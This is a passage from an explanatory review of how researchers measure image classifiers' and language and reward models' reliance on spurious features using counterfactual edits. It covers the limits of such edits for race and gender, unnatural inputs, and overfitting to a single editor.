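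One response is to search for attributes instead of listing them in advance. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a search that separates what an ImageNet classifier has learned about each class into components, which people then inspect. To confirm that a component was spurious, the researchers looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object, and used them to measure how much classifiers depended on the feature. The features came from a single classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, but ordinary classifiers also depended on them.

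*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, proposing causes for a behaviour and testing each with an edited prompt. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. Few analysts would have listed parameter names as a spurious attribute. But the paper warns that many of its explanations probably "miss important drivers" of the behaviour.

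A broad edit can also test attributes that the analyst hasn't listed. Replacing everything except the bird tests the water, the reeds, the boats and any watermark together. If the classifier's answers stay the same over many replacements, it probably uses none of these in those images. If the answers change, the analyst needs narrower edits to find out why. However, broad edits have larger side effects, and they can't test attributes of the bird's pixels, such as sharpness or lighting.

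### Changing someone's race or gender

To change the gender of a blond man in a CelebA photograph, an editor could lengthen his hair, remove his beard, add make-up or reshape his jaw. Each edit could give a different flip rate, and none of these rates obviously measures the effect of gender.

Some critics see a more basic problem than the choice of edit. If race and gender are social categories, made up partly of how people live and how others treat them, it is unclear what an analyst should hold fixed when changing a person's race or gender. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with the gender pay gap. Many factors affect pay, and it is difficult to decide which are gendered and should change along with gender. It is also unclear whether employers in the imagined world would still have a concept of gender.

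*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis, noting that Kohler-Hausmann and others question whether counterfactuals about race make sense. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten assumptions that people should check before using counterfactuals to assess fairness.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defends the causal view by pointing to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. It interprets these experiments as changing one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it. If employers invite fewer applicants with one set of names, they are responding to the names, whatever race is.

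This suggests reporting results as claims about the specific edit. For example, anyone can check the claim "swapping all gendered words changed 3% of the decisions" by repeating the edit, and its truth doesn't depend on a theory of gender. Likewise, GPT-3.5's rewrites of tweets support a claim about dialect, which is narrower than a claim about race. Testing edits to names, pronouns and explicit statements would support a broader claim if the results agreed. But even consistent results wouldn't show that a classifier is fair, since a model that ignores names can still use postcodes.

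### Inputs unlike anything met in use

Edits can produce inputs that no user would submit. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of answers that had no clear sentiment. GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to ask whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A reward model's score for that sentence is poor evidence of how the model scores normal complaints.

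Double rewriting doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In another sample from Reber and colleagues, an answer called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, although its label was "negative". It scored 0.100, and the first rewrite, which was more positive, scored 0.102. The second rewrite, meant to restore the original sentiment, called the soup "disappointing" and scored 0.051. The estimated effect of sentiment rose from 0.002 to 0.052 because the second rewrite was far more negative than the original. The researchers look for such cases by hand and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

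Making an edit more natural can conflict with keeping it small. A duck pasted onto a lake with its legs showing looks wrong, but hiding the legs changes more than the background. *Causal-Adapter* measures realism by the similarity between generated and real images, and minimality by the distance between an image and its edited version. Making an edit more realistic can also bring back the spurious correlation. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided image generators often fall back on biases in their training data, so even minor edits can cause spurious changes.

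Unnatural inputs distort the measure less when both versions are equally unnatural, as with Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Real photographs that contain only the spurious feature avoid the problem, but they don't come in matched pairs. Sometimes the analyst wants to test an unusual combination, such as a cow on a beach, because it does occasionally occur. It therefore helps to report results separately for replacements that could occur in use. A camera on a farm, for example, may never record most of the worst-case backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues found.

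### Methods trained on the edits that test them

Several mitigation methods train on edited pairs, and their developers measure reliance with the same kind of edit. As with SPIRE's grey boxes, a low flip rate may then show only that the network has learned to handle the edits.

Recent methods for language models also carry this risk. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses one editing pipeline to make the training and test sets and to produce the edits that the method uses at test time. One language model checks each rewrite, a second corrects any that fail, and the researchers discard those that fail again. But these checks can't show whether the method would work as well on another editor's rewrites. The risk is smaller for the paper's mathematics task, where an edit only replaces or removes a sentence stating an opinion.

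*DynaCF* (2026) reduces reward models' reliance on shortcuts using a sensitivity score, based on how much a preference changes when an editor neutralises features such as formatting and tone. If the editor can't produce a valid version of an answer, the method sets that answer's score to zero, the same as for a perfectly stable preference, so answers that are hard to edit look robust.

The obvious check is a held-out editor, which plays the same role for edits as a test set does for examples. Researchers would train with one editor and measure reliance with another that works differently. These invented flip rates show what they might find:

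| Training method | Editor used in training | Held-out editor |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20% | 16% |
| Training on edited pairs | 2% | 13% |

Training on edited pairs removed 90% of the flips on edits from the first editor but only about 20% on edits from other editors, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to the first editor. The comparison needs the ERM row as a baseline because some editors make stronger changes than others.

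For images, the held-out editor could fill the gap left by an object instead of covering it with a box. For text, it could be a person. A second language model is a weaker choice because it may make the same unintended changes as the first, such as tidying punctuation. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) create pairs another way. They specify a causal model of how a text is produced, change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the new text. They consider human-written counterfactuals costly and imperfect, so testing on both kinds would be safer than relying on either alone.

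### Which problems worst-group accuracy shares

Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on an editor, but the same problem affects it more, because photographs in different groups can differ in many ways. C's blurred birds are one example, and the exaggerated effects of length in reward models are another. Unnatural inputs are a problem for group accuracy only when the benchmark consists of edited images, as Waterbirds does.

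Worst-group accuracy handles necessary features better than the flip rate does, because a model that uses "not" correctly gets more answers right, which raises its group accuracies. But a gap between groups can still come from legitimate evidence. For example, the classifier that used the background for hidden birds had a gap of 10 points, while the one that guessed had none. Eisenstein includes worst-subgroup measures among the approaches that require knowledge of the task.

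Attributes the analyst hasn't named affect worst-group accuracy and counterfactual measures equally, since worst-group accuracy also requires the analyst to define the groups. The dispute about race and gender affects worst-group accuracy less, because nobody has to imagine the same person in a different category. Someone still has to assign each person to a category, which is already controversial with CelebA's binary labels.

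Classifiers can also overfit to tests of group accuracy, because researchers often train and select them using the same groups on which they report accuracy. Jo and colleagues in effect ran a held-out test when they changed which blond men appeared in the CelebA test set, and existing methods did much worse.
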